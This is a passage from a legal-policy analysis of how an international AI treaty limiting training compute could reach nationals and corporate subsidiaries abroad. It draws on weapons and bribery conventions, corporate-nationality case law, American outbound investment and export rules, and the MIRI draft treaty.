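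Article 8 of the convention contains another rule that would suit AI. It requires states to forbid companies from keeping false or hidden accounts for the purpose of foreign bribery. According to the OECD commentaries, this offence will generally occur in the company's home country even when the bribery occurs elsewhere, so it "can fill gaps" in the convention's reach. An AI treaty could similarly require companies to record and report all the computing power they buy or use, in any country. A false report filed at head office would then be an offence in the company's home country, and the prosecutor would not need jurisdiction over the training run itself.

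### Clauses that only permit it

The United Nations conventions against organised crime (2000), corruption (2003) and cybercrime (2024) make jurisdiction over nationals abroad optional. Under Article 22 of the cybercrime convention, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a state "shall" establish jurisdiction over offences on its territory, ships and aircraft, and "may also" do so when the offender is its national or a stateless person who habitually lives in its territory. This provision is slightly broader than those in the weapons treaties because it includes stateless residents, but like them it omits foreign citizens who live in the country permanently.

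The optional clause contains no dual-criminality condition, so each state decides whether to impose one. The cybercrime convention requires states to make companies liable for taking part in its offences, subject to their own legal principles, but does not require them to pursue a company for conduct abroad. However, a state must establish jurisdiction over a citizen whom it refuses to extradite because of her nationality.

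A treaty clause that permits states to legislate for their citizens abroad can affect cooperation, even though international law already allows such laws. Scher-Zagier argues that when a treaty endorses a ground of jurisdiction, other parties may in certain cases have to recognise it and assist with the investigation. His argument concerns jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality, which the same treaty paragraph allows, but it should also apply to jurisdiction based on the offender's.

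Negotiators choose "may" largely because legal traditions differ. The Council of Europe notes that civil-law states, such as those of continental Europe, use nationality jurisdiction most often. Ryngaert found that common-law states traditionally reserve it for serious crimes. But crime treaties cover many offences that are not especially serious. The Budapest drafters, for example, recognised that a party might punish illegal access to a computer with a fairly short prison term. A duty to prosecute nationals for every such offence worldwide would require a common-law government to abandon its usual practice, and if it refused, the treaty would lose a member.

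This probably explains why the weapons treaties are stricter, though the explanation is an inference from the pattern. Testing a nuclear weapon and producing nerve gas are serious offences, so even a state that rarely prosecutes citizens for conduct abroad can make an exception for them. Habit also plays a part. The 1988 UN drug trafficking convention made territorial jurisdiction compulsory and nationality jurisdiction optional, and Scher-Zagier found that later conventions largely followed it. The negotiators of the cybercrime convention paid little attention to its jurisdiction article because they were arguing about which conduct to criminalise. The negotiators of an AI treaty could easily end up with "may" in the same way.

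### "Jurisdiction or control" without nationality

Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". Article 5 of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons similarly requires each party to prevent and suppress prohibited activity "undertaken by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control".

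It is unclear whether a citizen in another country is under her state's "jurisdiction". She is if the word includes jurisdiction to prescribe, because her state may legislate for her anywhere, but not if it means the places and people over which a state has actual authority. A state that has never extended its law to citizens abroad could argue that they are outside its jurisdiction for that reason, which makes the duty circular. It is also unclear whether companies are covered. The nuclear weapons treaty refers to "persons", which can include companies, while the biological weapons article mentions neither people nor companies. Neither treaty has a dual-criminality condition.

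British law suggests that the vaguer wording can delay coverage of nationals abroad. *National Implementation Measures* (Pearson and Sims, 1998) says that the Biological Weapons Act 1974 exactly reproduced the convention's prohibitions. By 1998 the government had concluded that this law was less comprehensive than the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which covered UK persons abroad from the start, under a treaty that expressly required this for individuals. Parliament did not extend the biological weapons offence to acts by UK persons overseas until 2001, in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act. Attitudes to legislating for conduct abroad had also changed between 1974 and 1996, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

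The convention's wording also led to very different penalties. Pearson and Sims report that a British court could imprison an offender for life, while Belgium's 1978 law set a maximum of one year. They considered both laws compatible with Article IV, but found it far from clear that all parties had taken the measures the article requires.

### The wordings applied to the three-state case

In the three-state example, the wordings lead to different results only when the activity moves entirely to C. Suppose C is outside the treaty and allows large training runs. The table covers the two cases hardest for A. In the first, the engineer, a citizen of A, emigrates to C and trains a model there. In the second, the company's branch in C starts a run that nobody in A ordered.

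| Wording | Must A's law cover the engineer? | Must A's law cover the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban and draft biological weapons protocol | Yes | No |
| Budapest Convention | No, because the run is legal in C | No, for the same reason |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | Only if A's principles for other crimes abroad would cover her, with no dual-criminality rule | Depends on A's rules for companies |
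| UN crime conventions | No, but A may choose to cover her | No, but A may choose to cover it |
| Biological Weapons Convention and nuclear weapons ban | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the strictest wording requires A to cover the engineer, and none clearly requires it to cover the company. If the test ban's clause said "natural and legal persons" instead of "natural persons", it would clearly require A to cover the company, at least for a branch that is legally part of it.

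The engineer might also take a job with a foreign laboratory in C and help with a run that her foreign colleagues control. Pearson and Sims explain that in 1998, helping someone make chemical weapons was generally an offence under British common law, but not if the recipient was a foreigner overseas, because that foreigner had committed no offence under British law. The government proposed a separate offence to close this gap. An AI statute would need a similar offence, or it could fail to cover a citizen who did essential work on a forbidden run that someone else carried out.

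### Should an AI treaty make the clause mandatory?

The case for covering nationals abroad depends partly on whether governments see an illegal training run as closer to a nuclear test or to computer fraud. A government that believes a single run could cause a catastrophe has good reason to cover its citizens everywhere, and could treat the offence as serious even under the common-law tradition. If a government sees the limit as a precaution, set at a somewhat arbitrary number of operations, it will find it harder to justify imprisoning a citizen for work that was legal where she did it.

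The main argument for a mandatory clause is that citizens could otherwise escape the treaty by moving to a country that has not joined it. Pearson and Sims argued that similar laws in all parties would prevent safe havens for offenders. Their argument concerned havens inside the treaty, but a nationality clause also gives some protection against havens outside it, because an engineer who wanted to visit or return home could not ignore her own state's law. The clause cannot cover foreigners, or a citizen who gives up her nationality before she starts work.

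A clear duty is also easier to monitor. Pearson and Sims pointed out that the OPCW could measure national laws against the chemical weapons treaty, and tell governments what they still had to do, because the treaty plainly requires penal legislation. An AI treaty body could not do this with a "may" clause, since a state that ignored it would not have breached the treaty. The OECD's review system is an alternative, but it requires repeated examination of each country's law and a group of governments willing to criticise one another.

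There is only weak evidence that a mandatory clause would drive states away, as negotiators might fear. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a clause and 193 parties. The UN cybercrime convention has an optional one. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that two years after the convention's adoption, only three of the 40 states it needs had ratified it. Its critics have concentrated on censorship and human rights, so the slow start is not evidence against optional clauses either. The wording on nationals does not seem to have decided whether governments joined either treaty.

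The risk of abuse is a more serious objection. A repressive government could use a mandatory clause to charge researchers who had fled abroad, and then ask other parties to help find them. It could pass such a law without a treaty, but a treaty that required the law would make the request look more legitimate. Negotiators could reduce this danger by letting states refuse assistance when a prosecution appears to be political, as many extradition treaties do.

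On balance, the case for requiring states to cover their nationals is strong if the clause applies only to the central prohibition, such as training above the treaty's limit, and has no dual-criminality condition for training runs in states outside the treaty. For lesser duties, such as filing reports on time, the treaty could follow the OECD's model and let jurisdiction over nationals depend on how each state treats similar offences. To cover companies, the clause would need to name legal persons and make them liable whatever the nationality of the employee who started the run.

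## Which companies count as a state's own

A treaty clause that covers a state's "legal persons" needs a rule for which companies belong to which state. An engineer's nationality is usually clear from a passport, but a frontier AI developer may register in one country, keep its head office in another, take money from investors in a third and train its models through a subsidiary in a fourth. Britain's chemical weapons statute uses the place of incorporation, while some American sanctions also cover foreign companies that Americans own. Whether a developer can avoid the treaty by setting up a new company depends on which rule is used.

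### Incorporation, seat and control

Under the incorporation test, a company has the nationality of the state under whose law its founders formed it. Anyone can check this in a public register. But founders can pick almost any country for a filing fee, and owners who dislike the home state's law can reincorporate the company elsewhere.

Under the seat test, a company belongs to the state where its central management works. That location is harder to fake because senior staff have to be there, but it is also harder to prove, especially if the directors live in several countries and meet by video.

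Under the control test, a company has the nationality of the people or firms that own or direct it. Of these tests, only this one usually gives a foreign subsidiary its parent's nationality. It gives no clear answer when the owners come from several countries, and a company's nationality can change whenever its shares are transferred.

States mostly determine a company's nationality by where it is incorporated or has its seat. The arbitration tribunal in *SOABI v. Senegal* (1984) reached this conclusion, and *The Relevance of the 2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (Castro Gonzalez, 2026) cites the case for the general rule. The tribunal found that foreign control does not normally decide nationality, although a legislature may use it in exceptional cases. A legislature could therefore put a control test in an AI statute, but that would depart from normal practice.

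Treaties can also combine the tests. In the *Yaung Chi* arbitration, the investment treaty protected only companies that had both local incorporation and effective local management. Requiring both makes sense in a treaty that gives companies rights, because it stops shell companies from claiming them. But if a treaty imposes duties, a developer could avoid them by registering in state A and being managed from state B, since it would then belong to neither. An AI treaty should treat either incorporation or management as enough, even though some companies would then have two home states.

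### The Barcelona Traction judgment

The leading case on corporate nationality concerned the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, a Canadian company with an electricity business in Spain. Belgian nationals held an estimated 88% of its shares at the critical time, according to the United Nations. Measures by the Spanish authorities left the company economically defunct. Belgium, not Canada, took Spain to the International Court of Justice, seeking compensation for the Belgian shareholders.

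In 1970 the Court held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim, because Spain's measures had been directed at the company, which was Canadian. It gave the right to protect a company to the state where the company is incorporated and has its registered office. The Court reasoned that if every shareholder's state could sue, one injury to a company could produce claims from many governments.

The company's links with Canada went well beyond its registration. It had been Canadian for more than fifty years, and for many years it had kept its accounts and share register and held board meetings there. The Court mentioned these links, so it did not have to decide what happens when a company is registered in one state but all its real connections are with another.

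The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, addressed that situation in its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection, which deal with claims that a state brings for injuries to its nationals. Under Article 9, a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, unless foreigners control it, it has no substantial business there, and its management and financial control are both in one other state. In that case, it has the nationality of that other state. A company managed from one foreign country and financially controlled from another therefore keeps the nationality of the state where it is incorporated.

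The exception would cover a developer that registered in state C, put no staff or chips there, and ran everything from A under the control of A's nationals. It would not cover a subsidiary with a working data centre in C, because running a data centre is a substantial business. Article 9 therefore prevents a company from escaping through registration alone, but it does little about training that a group actually moves abroad.

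Lawyers disagree about the authority of Article 9. Enabulele and Ewere (2013) argue against it in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, saying that Barcelona Traction made incorporation alone decisive. Castro Gonzalez accepts that the draft articles are not binding but thinks most of them, including Article 9, can reasonably be taken as customary law. Treaty negotiators can avoid this dispute by defining which companies count as a state's nationals. If they write only "nationals", a court would probably look first at where a company is incorporated, and might consider nothing else.

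The Commission wanted only one state to be able to claim for each company, so that a government accused of wrongdoing would not face several claimants. That concern does not apply to a ban on dangerous training runs, which is a good reason not to copy the diplomatic rule. Two states can forbid the same company to carry out such runs, and if one fails to enforce its ban, the other still can.

Castro Gonzalez quotes the legal scholar Moshe Hirsch, who preferred to define nationality according to its purpose in each area of law. The opposing view is that such a basic term should have the same meaning everywhere, for stability. American law already takes the flexible approach. A company incorporated in the United States counts as American under the government's rules on investment abroad. But if foreign nationals control it, the government treats it as foreign when reviewing investments into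 the country, according to the law firm Troutman.

### Why a foreign subsidiary is normally foreign

A subsidiary is a separate legal person from the company that owns it. It signs its own contracts, owes its own debts and normally has the nationality of the state where it was formed. In the *Diallo* case, which Guinea brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice applied this separation to Diallo, a businessman with stakes in two Congolese companies. Guinea could claim for injuries to him and to his rights as a shareholder, but not for injuries to the companies, because they were Congolese.

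The same separation shields shareholders from liability, so a parent company does not normally commit an offence just because its subsidiary does. A branch, unlike a subsidiary, is legally part of the company that opened it. If A's statute covers only companies incorporated in A, it covers their branches in C. It stops applying to a branch's operations once the company turns the branch into a subsidiary incorporated in C, even if the chips, staff and model stay where they were.

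A state can still make its law effective against such a subsidiary by requiring the parent to stop forbidden conduct, punishing the parent for failing to prevent it, or applying the ban to the subsidiary itself.

### Making the parent answerable

State A can place a duty on a parent company without treating the subsidiary as A's national. The parent is a company of A, so A can order it to use its power over the subsidiary and punish the parent if it does not. The American rules on investment in Chinese technology work this way.

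Under section 7 of the United Kingdom's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if a person "associated" with it pays a bribe to win it business or an advantage. The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone at head office knew. The company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The person who paid needs no connection with the United Kingdom, and the payment can take place anywhere, so section 7 avoids the gap in Bulgarian law for bribes paid through foreign employees.

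A subsidiary is an associated person only if it performs services for its parent or on its parent's behalf, so ownership alone is not enough. A subsidiary that trains a model for the parent to sell would probably qualify, but one that trains a model for its own customers might not, even if the parent eventually received the profits. An AI statute that borrowed section 7 should therefore state that a subsidiary is always associated with its parent.

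Section 7 puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that its procedures were adequate. This suits cases where the evidence is in the company's own files, as it would be after a secret training run. But the offence arises only once someone has paid a bribe, so an AI law on the same model would punish the parent only after the training run had begun. A duty to have the procedures in place, which a regulator could check beforehand, would do more to prevent the run.

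### Applying the law to the subsidiary itself

The United States sometimes applies its sanctions directly to foreign companies. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers American sanctions, defines who is covered by the Cuba sanctions in *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985). The definition includes any corporation, "wherever organized or doing business", that American citizens, residents or companies own or control. A French company with an American parent therefore has to obey the Cuba rules as though it were American.

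The Iran sanctions are narrower. Since 2012 they have barred foreign companies that an American owns or controls from knowingly doing business with Iran that an American could not lawfully do. Under the regulation, a company counts as owned or controlled if an American holds at least 50% of its equity by vote or value, holds a majority of the board seats, or otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions. The prohibition applies to the foreign company, but the United States can impose the civil penalty on the American parent, so it can collect a fine without help from the country where the subsidiary operates.

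Applying the law directly to a foreign subsidiary leaves fewer loopholes than placing a duty on its parent, because the parent cannot excuse itself by showing that it tried to stop the subsidiary. But it requires the state to claim more authority, since the state is giving orders to a company that another state regards as its own. Other governments have objected to such orders.

### The American rules on investment abroad

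The closest existing model for an AI statute is Part 850 of title 31 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect on 2 January 2025. It restricts investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. It defines which companies are American, when an American company controls a foreign one, and what the American company must then do. It does not regulate training, so it would not stop an American company's subsidiary from training a model of any size.

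The U.S. Treasury's *§ 850.229* (2024) defines a US person as any citizen, lawful permanent resident, company organised under American law, including its foreign branches, or person in the United States. This definition is wider than the nationality clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An engineer with a green card would remain covered after leaving the United States.

A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but it is a "controlled foreign entity" if a US person is its parent. The U.S. Treasury's *§ 850.219* (2024) defines a parent as someone who holds more than 50% of a company's votes or of the voting power on its board. A general partner or managing member also counts as a parent whatever its share, as does the investment adviser to a pooled fund.

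Corporate groups often have several layers, and the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) sets out how to calculate voting interests through them. If a company holds a majority of an intermediate company, the rule attributes to it all the votes the intermediate company holds in the company below. If it holds 50% or less, the rule attributes only a proportionate share. Suppose a developer owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a training company. The developer has only a 36% economic interest in the training company (0.6 × 0.6), but the rule attributes the full 60% to it, so it is a parent. If it owned 50% of the holding company, its attributed share would fall to 30% (0.5 × 0.6) and it would not be a parent. Holding another 25% directly would bring its total to 55% and make it a parent.

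This calculation stops a group from hiding control behind layers of companies. It does not cover a developer that holds exactly half the votes and half the board seats, though the Iran rule would. It also does not cover a developer that owns 30% but supplies the chips, code and senior researchers under contract.

Under the U.S. Treasury's rule, American companies may not make a prohibited investment, and no US person may knowingly direct one through somebody else. If an American company controls a foreign subsidiary, *§ 850.302* requires it to "take all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any deal by the subsidiary that would be illegal for an American. If the subsidiary makes such a deal anyway, officials consider whether the parent had compliance agreements with it and used its shareholder rights, and whether the group had training and internal controls. If the subsidiary makes a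 less sensitive deal, the parent must notify the Treasury.

A company cannot protect itself by failing to find out whom it is investing in, because Treasury may treat it as having had reason to know a fact that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. Officials look at the questions the company asked, the contractual promises it sought, the warning signs it saw, and whether it avoided learning the truth. A similar standard would suit AI training, because a parent that approves its subsidiary's budget can find out how many chips the subsidiary is renting far more easily than an outside investor can.

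### The training thresholds and the proposal to drop them

Part 850 sorts AI investments partly by the computation used to train the target company's system. Section 850.224 prohibits an investment if the company develops a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Section 850.217 requires notification above 10^23 operations. The rule also covers some systems because of their intended use, such as military use or mass surveillance, regardless of training computation.

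These figures may not last. Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in December 2025, and in October 2026 Treasury proposed replacement regulations. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the new rules would prohibit investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", the US government's new term for AI systems in general. The compute thresholds would no longer decide whether an AI investment was lawful.

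The 2024 rules remain in force for now. Comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026, and Treasury must issue final regulations by 13 March 2027, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The proposal would keep the programme's general framework and add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern.

Abolishing the threshold would spare investors from working out how much computation a Chinese company had used. But a treaty that limits only the largest training runs needs a threshold, because the statutes implementing it have to separate permitted runs from forbidden ones. Those statutes could borrow the older structure, in which a parent reports its subsidiaries' runs above a lower limit and must prevent those above a higher one. The reports would give the regulator some warning before a subsidiary reached the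 higher limit.

The results so far are hard to interpret. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months. In estimating the 2024 rule's cost, Treasury assumed 318 transactions a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the estimate included prohibited deals as well as notifiable ones and Treasury had raised it to allow for gaps in its data. Investors may also have abandoned deals because of the rule or failed to report them. The number of notifications also does not show how often a parent stopped its subsidiary from investing, the information that would most help drafters of an AI statute.

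One commenter objected that the U.S. Treasury's definition of a controlled foreign entity could affect investors who are not American. Treasury replied that its rule covered a narrower set of firms and activities than critics suggested, but this does not fully answer the objection for the investors the rule does affect. An AI statute would have the same effect. If A's developer owns 60% of a company in C, the local investors who own the other 40% also lose the profits from a training run that their own country allows. In both cases, investors can at least find out who the majority owner is before they invest.

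### Chinese companies' units in Singapore

A company can be registered in one country but controlled from another, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The sales were legal, even though all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

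These customers are Singaporean under an incorporation test and Chinese under a control test. Article 9 would also make them Singaporean if they do substantial business in Singapore, but buying AI services is not enough to determine whether they do.

American law treats such units inconsistently. The investment rules cover companies located or organised in China and certain companies that Chinese persons own or control. An American fund buying shares in one of these units might therefore need to treat it as Chinese, while OpenAI could lawfully sell it AI services. The October 2026 proposal would widen this difference. For companies on the Pentagon list, it would prohibit investments that now require only notification, according to WilmerHale.

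Constantin calls Singapore a "side door", but the sales alone do not show that the Chinese groups set up these units to avoid American restrictions, because large technology companies have ordinary reasons to operate there. A sale to a subsidiary also does not prove that its parent used the service. The case does show that a supplier can comply fully with the law while serving a group that the supplier's government distrusts.

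The choice between an incorporation test and a control test matters for the proposal by Scher and colleagues to curb sales of AI chips to states outside the treaty. If Singapore joined and China did not, an incorporation test would let a Chinese company buy chips through its Singapore subsidiary. The statute would therefore need a control test for customers, even if it used incorporation to decide which developers counted as the state's own.

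### A 60% subsidiary under each test

Suppose a developer has its registered office and headquarters in A and holds 60% of the shares, votes and board seats in a subsidiary registered in C, which is not a party to the treaty. Local investors hold the rest. The subsidiary has its own data centre, executives and board in C. Its managers, none of whom are citizens of A, start a training run above the treaty limit. The parent provided capital years ago but did not order the run.

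| Rule in A's statute | Whose company is the subsidiary? | Result in A |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | C's | The ban does not apply to the subsidiary |
| Seat of management | C's, unless executives in A really run it | The ban does not apply on these facts |
| Draft Article 9 | C's, even if executives in A run it, because the data centre is a substantial business | The ban does not apply to the subsidiary |
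| Control | A's | The subsidiary breaks A's law |
| Duty on the parent, as in Part 850 | C's | The parent breaks A's law unless it took all reasonable steps |
| Failure to prevent, as in the Bribery Act | C's | The parent is liable if the subsidiary trained the model on its behalf, unless the parent had adequate procedures |
| Direct application, as in the Iran sanctions | C's | The subsidiary breaks A's law and A can fine the parent |

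The usual tests of nationality all fail here, so State A needs either a control test or a rule that holds the parent responsible. If the developer cut its stake to exactly 50% of the shares, votes and board seats, the Part 850 duty would no longer apply, but the Iran rule would. A statute that uses a fixed percentage should at least start at 50%, not just above it.

"All reasonable steps" also needs a more precise meaning for AI. In many countries a shareholder with 60% of the votes can replace the directors, but needs a larger majority to change the company's constitution. The training run may be finished by the time a new board takes over, so the parent needs its powers in advance. A's statute could forbid the parent to invest in a foreign AI company unless it can veto large purchases of computing power, see the subsidiary's training records and stop a run that exceeds the limit. The statute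 could also require the parent to notify A's regulator if the subsidiary ignored its orders.

A treaty should probably make this duty on parents compulsory and let each state choose whether to apply its law to subsidiaries directly. The parent has offices, managers and money in A, and A can regulate it while accepting that the subsidiary is a company of C. The duty should cover any developer that has half the votes in the subsidiary or decides in practice what the subsidiary trains. The test of practical control is vaguer than a percentage, and some companies will be unsure whether it covers them. But if the duty depended only on votes, a developer could escape it by quickly reducing its shareholding and keeping control through its contracts for chips and staff.

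## What AI treaty drafts and American AI rules say about nationals abroad

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets an exact limit on the size of a training run, but it has no clear rule on who must obey it outside the countries that join. American AI rules define "US person" in detail and apply to such people anywhere in the world, but the rule now in force restricts work for weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, whatever the size of the model. An implementing statute would need a limit like the one in the draft and a definition of covered persons like the American one.

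### The limits in the MIRI draft

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). The limit is 10^23 for post-training (further training of an existing model), which includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty. Runs above 10^22 that aren't banned need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the facility.

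These limits are low enough that a citizen who goes abroad could exceed them without the resources of a leading developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so training either of these 2025 models again from scratch would break the ban.

Article IV also obliges each party "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct runs above the limits. Article II defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction" or "entity". The draft also has no equivalent of Article VII(1)(c) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which extends a state's penal law to its citizens abroad. Scher and colleagues call their text an illustrative example and leave much of the detail to annexes, so they probably did not deliberately reject such a clause.

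### What "within its jurisdiction" could mean

The phrase is as unclear as "jurisdiction or control" in the Biological Weapons Convention. On a narrow reading, it covers only entities in the state's territory or in places the state controls, such as a ship or a military base. On a broad reading, it covers everyone for whom the state may make rules, including its nationals abroad.

The text mostly favours the narrow reading. Article I mentions measures against development "by and within non-Party states and jurisdictions", where "jurisdictions" must mean places or their governments. The reporting duty in Article IV also applies to runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", and it provides for inspectors at the training facility. State A could not send inspectors into a data centre in state C, a non-party, unless C agreed, so the reporting duty makes little sense for a citizen of A who works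 there. The same phrase should mean the same thing in both paragraphs.

The best textual argument for the broad reading is that Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", and "borders" would have been enough if jurisdiction meant territory. But "jurisdictions" may add only the ships and bases. The treaty's purpose supports the broad reading more strongly, because Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and international courts read treaty terms in light of the treaty's purpose.

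The broad reading also has no obvious limit. Under the protective principle, a state may claim to regulate even some foreigners abroad. If "jurisdiction" means everyone a state may regulate, each party would have a duty to forbid large training runs by every person on earth. The drafters can hardly have intended that, but the phrase gives a court no basis for including nationals abroad but excluding foreigners there.

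The table applies both readings to cases in which the chips are in C, which is outside the treaty and allows the run.

| Who acts | Must A forbid it on the narrow reading? | On the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|
| A company in A trains a model on chips it rents in C | Yes | Yes |
| The company's branch in C trains one that nobody in A ordered | Arguably, since the branch is part of a company in A | Yes |
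| A subsidiary formed in C trains one | No | Only if A treats the subsidiary as its own |
| An engineer, a citizen of A, emigrates to C and trains one | No | Yes, if a human being is an "entity" |
| An investor in A pays a laboratory in C to train one | Doubtful, because Article IV forbids only conducting a run | Doubtful, for the same reason |

The result in the first row is better than the narrow reading might suggest, because Article IV depends on where the entity is, not where the chips are. A company with its head office in A is therefore still covered if it rents computing power abroad, provided that its own staff run the training.

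The word "entity" in the fourth row is ambiguous. American statutes often contrast an entity with an individual, so a defence lawyer could argue that a lone engineer is not one. Article IV, read broadly, could then cover companies abroad but not human beings, the reverse of the Chemical Weapons Convention's coverage. Writing "natural and legal persons" instead would solve this with no drawback.

### Research, and help with research

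A related clause restricts research into better AI methods and chips. The online version, *Article VIII*, requires each party to "prohibit and prevent Banned Research by any entity within its jurisdiction", so it leaves the same doubt about whether citizens abroad are covered. It also forbids helping with such research, including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing or supplying controlled chips.

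That list binds only governments. It begins "No Party shall assist", and unlike Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the article does not require a party to forbid its citizens and companies from doing the same things. A could therefore comply with *Article VIII* while a private investor on its territory paid for banned research in C. A parliament that made the listed acts offences in its statute would go further than the article requires.

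Article IX of the draft requires penalties for "domestic researchers and organizations", which at least covers individuals. But "domestic" most naturally describes where people work, so the wording would include a foreign researcher working in country A and leave out a citizen of A working in country C.

The gap is more serious for research than for training. The draft's limits on chip sales would make large training runs outside the treaty difficult for anyone, but a researcher looking for a better algorithm needs far fewer chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit would achieve what once took 9 × 10^24. If research stopped only inside the treaty, a handful of emigrants could keep part of that trend going and publish their results.

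Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. A nationality clause for research would therefore affect few people, and governments could notify many of them individually.

The list is open to objection because it includes teaching and publishing. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban. Prosecuting a citizen for publishing an algorithm in a country where that is legal would be even harder to defend. A treaty could reasonably require states to punish nationals who carry out or fund banned research abroad, and let each state decide whether to punish teaching and publishing.

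### Why the draft might manage without the clause

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. If it did, an emigrant would usually move to another State Party, whose own ban would apply to her, so the narrow reading would leave few gaps. For the remaining states, their proposal relies on export controls, sanctions and visa bans, with direct disruption of a dangerous project as a last resort.

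These measures do not replace a law covering nationals abroad. Sanctions put pressure on a government or a company, which may be excessive or useless when the problem is one engineer. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing the agreement in stages, so important states could remain outside it for years.

Another sentence in Article I could make a nationality law more effective. Under it, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" against development in non-party states. If A charged its citizen over a training run in C and she then travelled to B, a State Party, A could argue that B must not shield her. States could dispute whether a prosecution is a "reasonable measure", so a treaty should list it as one.

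A nationality clause would also raise the dispute over Taiwan's status, which the draft tries to avoid. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept the treaty's rules without becoming a party, as it does for nuclear inspections. But China regards the people of Taiwan as its nationals, so it could claim that a nationality clause requires it to apply its criminal law to engineers in Taiwan. The arrangement with Taiwan would have to rule that out.

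### A compute-cap treaty and the Council of Europe convention

A separate draft treaty for a global cap on training computation has less text on jurisdiction but prohibits a broader range of acts. It would require each party to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP. The provision does not specify whom the prohibition covers or where it applies. A state could read it as a duty to prohibit these acts wherever its law can apply, but most governments would assume that it covered only their own territory.

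Another article makes each state responsible for regulating developers who carry out dangerous activities "under said State Party's jurisdiction", which repeats the ambiguity in the MIRI draft. The compute-cap text lets states adopt stricter rules than it requires, so a government could choose to cover its citizens abroad. A ban on possession and use could then mean that a citizen who used a forbidden model on holiday in C committed an offence under home law, and few parliaments would want that.

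The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Article 3, which sets the convention's scope, covers activities in the life cycle of AI systems. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting for them, and must "address" the risks from other private firms in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The article does not mention nationality or conduct abroad. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very large model and keep it in the laboratory without coming under the convention. This exemption is understandable in a treaty about how AI systems treat people, but it makes the article a poor model for a limit on training.

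### The American export rule on "support"

Unlike most export controls, which apply to goods, section 744.6 of the US Export Administration Regulations, in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to people wherever they are, even if no American product is involved. It covers the same US persons as the outbound investment rules, and also some refugees and people with asylum. An American who works for a foreign subsidiary must therefore obey it, although the subsidiary need not.

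A US person needs a licence to "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or military-intelligence users in China and several other countries. Support includes moving goods between two foreign countries. It also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist these programmes or users, so an engineer's ordinary salaried work can break the rule.

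In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued a policy statement on AI training. A US person may need a licence for work that they know will help train a model for a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies only if they also know the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement interprets the existing rule and creates no new offence.

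Model size doesn't matter under section 744.6. If the emigrant engineer were American, she would need a licence to train even a small model for Chinese military intelligence, but she could train the largest model in the world for a commercial laboratory in C without breaking the section. The section is a good guide to the persons and forms of help that an AI statute should cover, but not to the activity it should forbid.

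The United States has already applied this kind of rule to the chip industry. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring US persons to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule meant. The United States thus changed how a Dutch company operated in China by regulating some of its staff. In October 2023, the department exempted US persons who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly exempt citizens whose work another party has approved.

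### Senator Hawley's bill on AI work in China

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban in January 2025. His bill, S.321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would forbid US persons to intentionally conduct AI research or development in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The ban would also apply outside China if the work was for or with a Chinese university, research institute, company or government body. Attempting, conspiring and aiding would also be unlawful.

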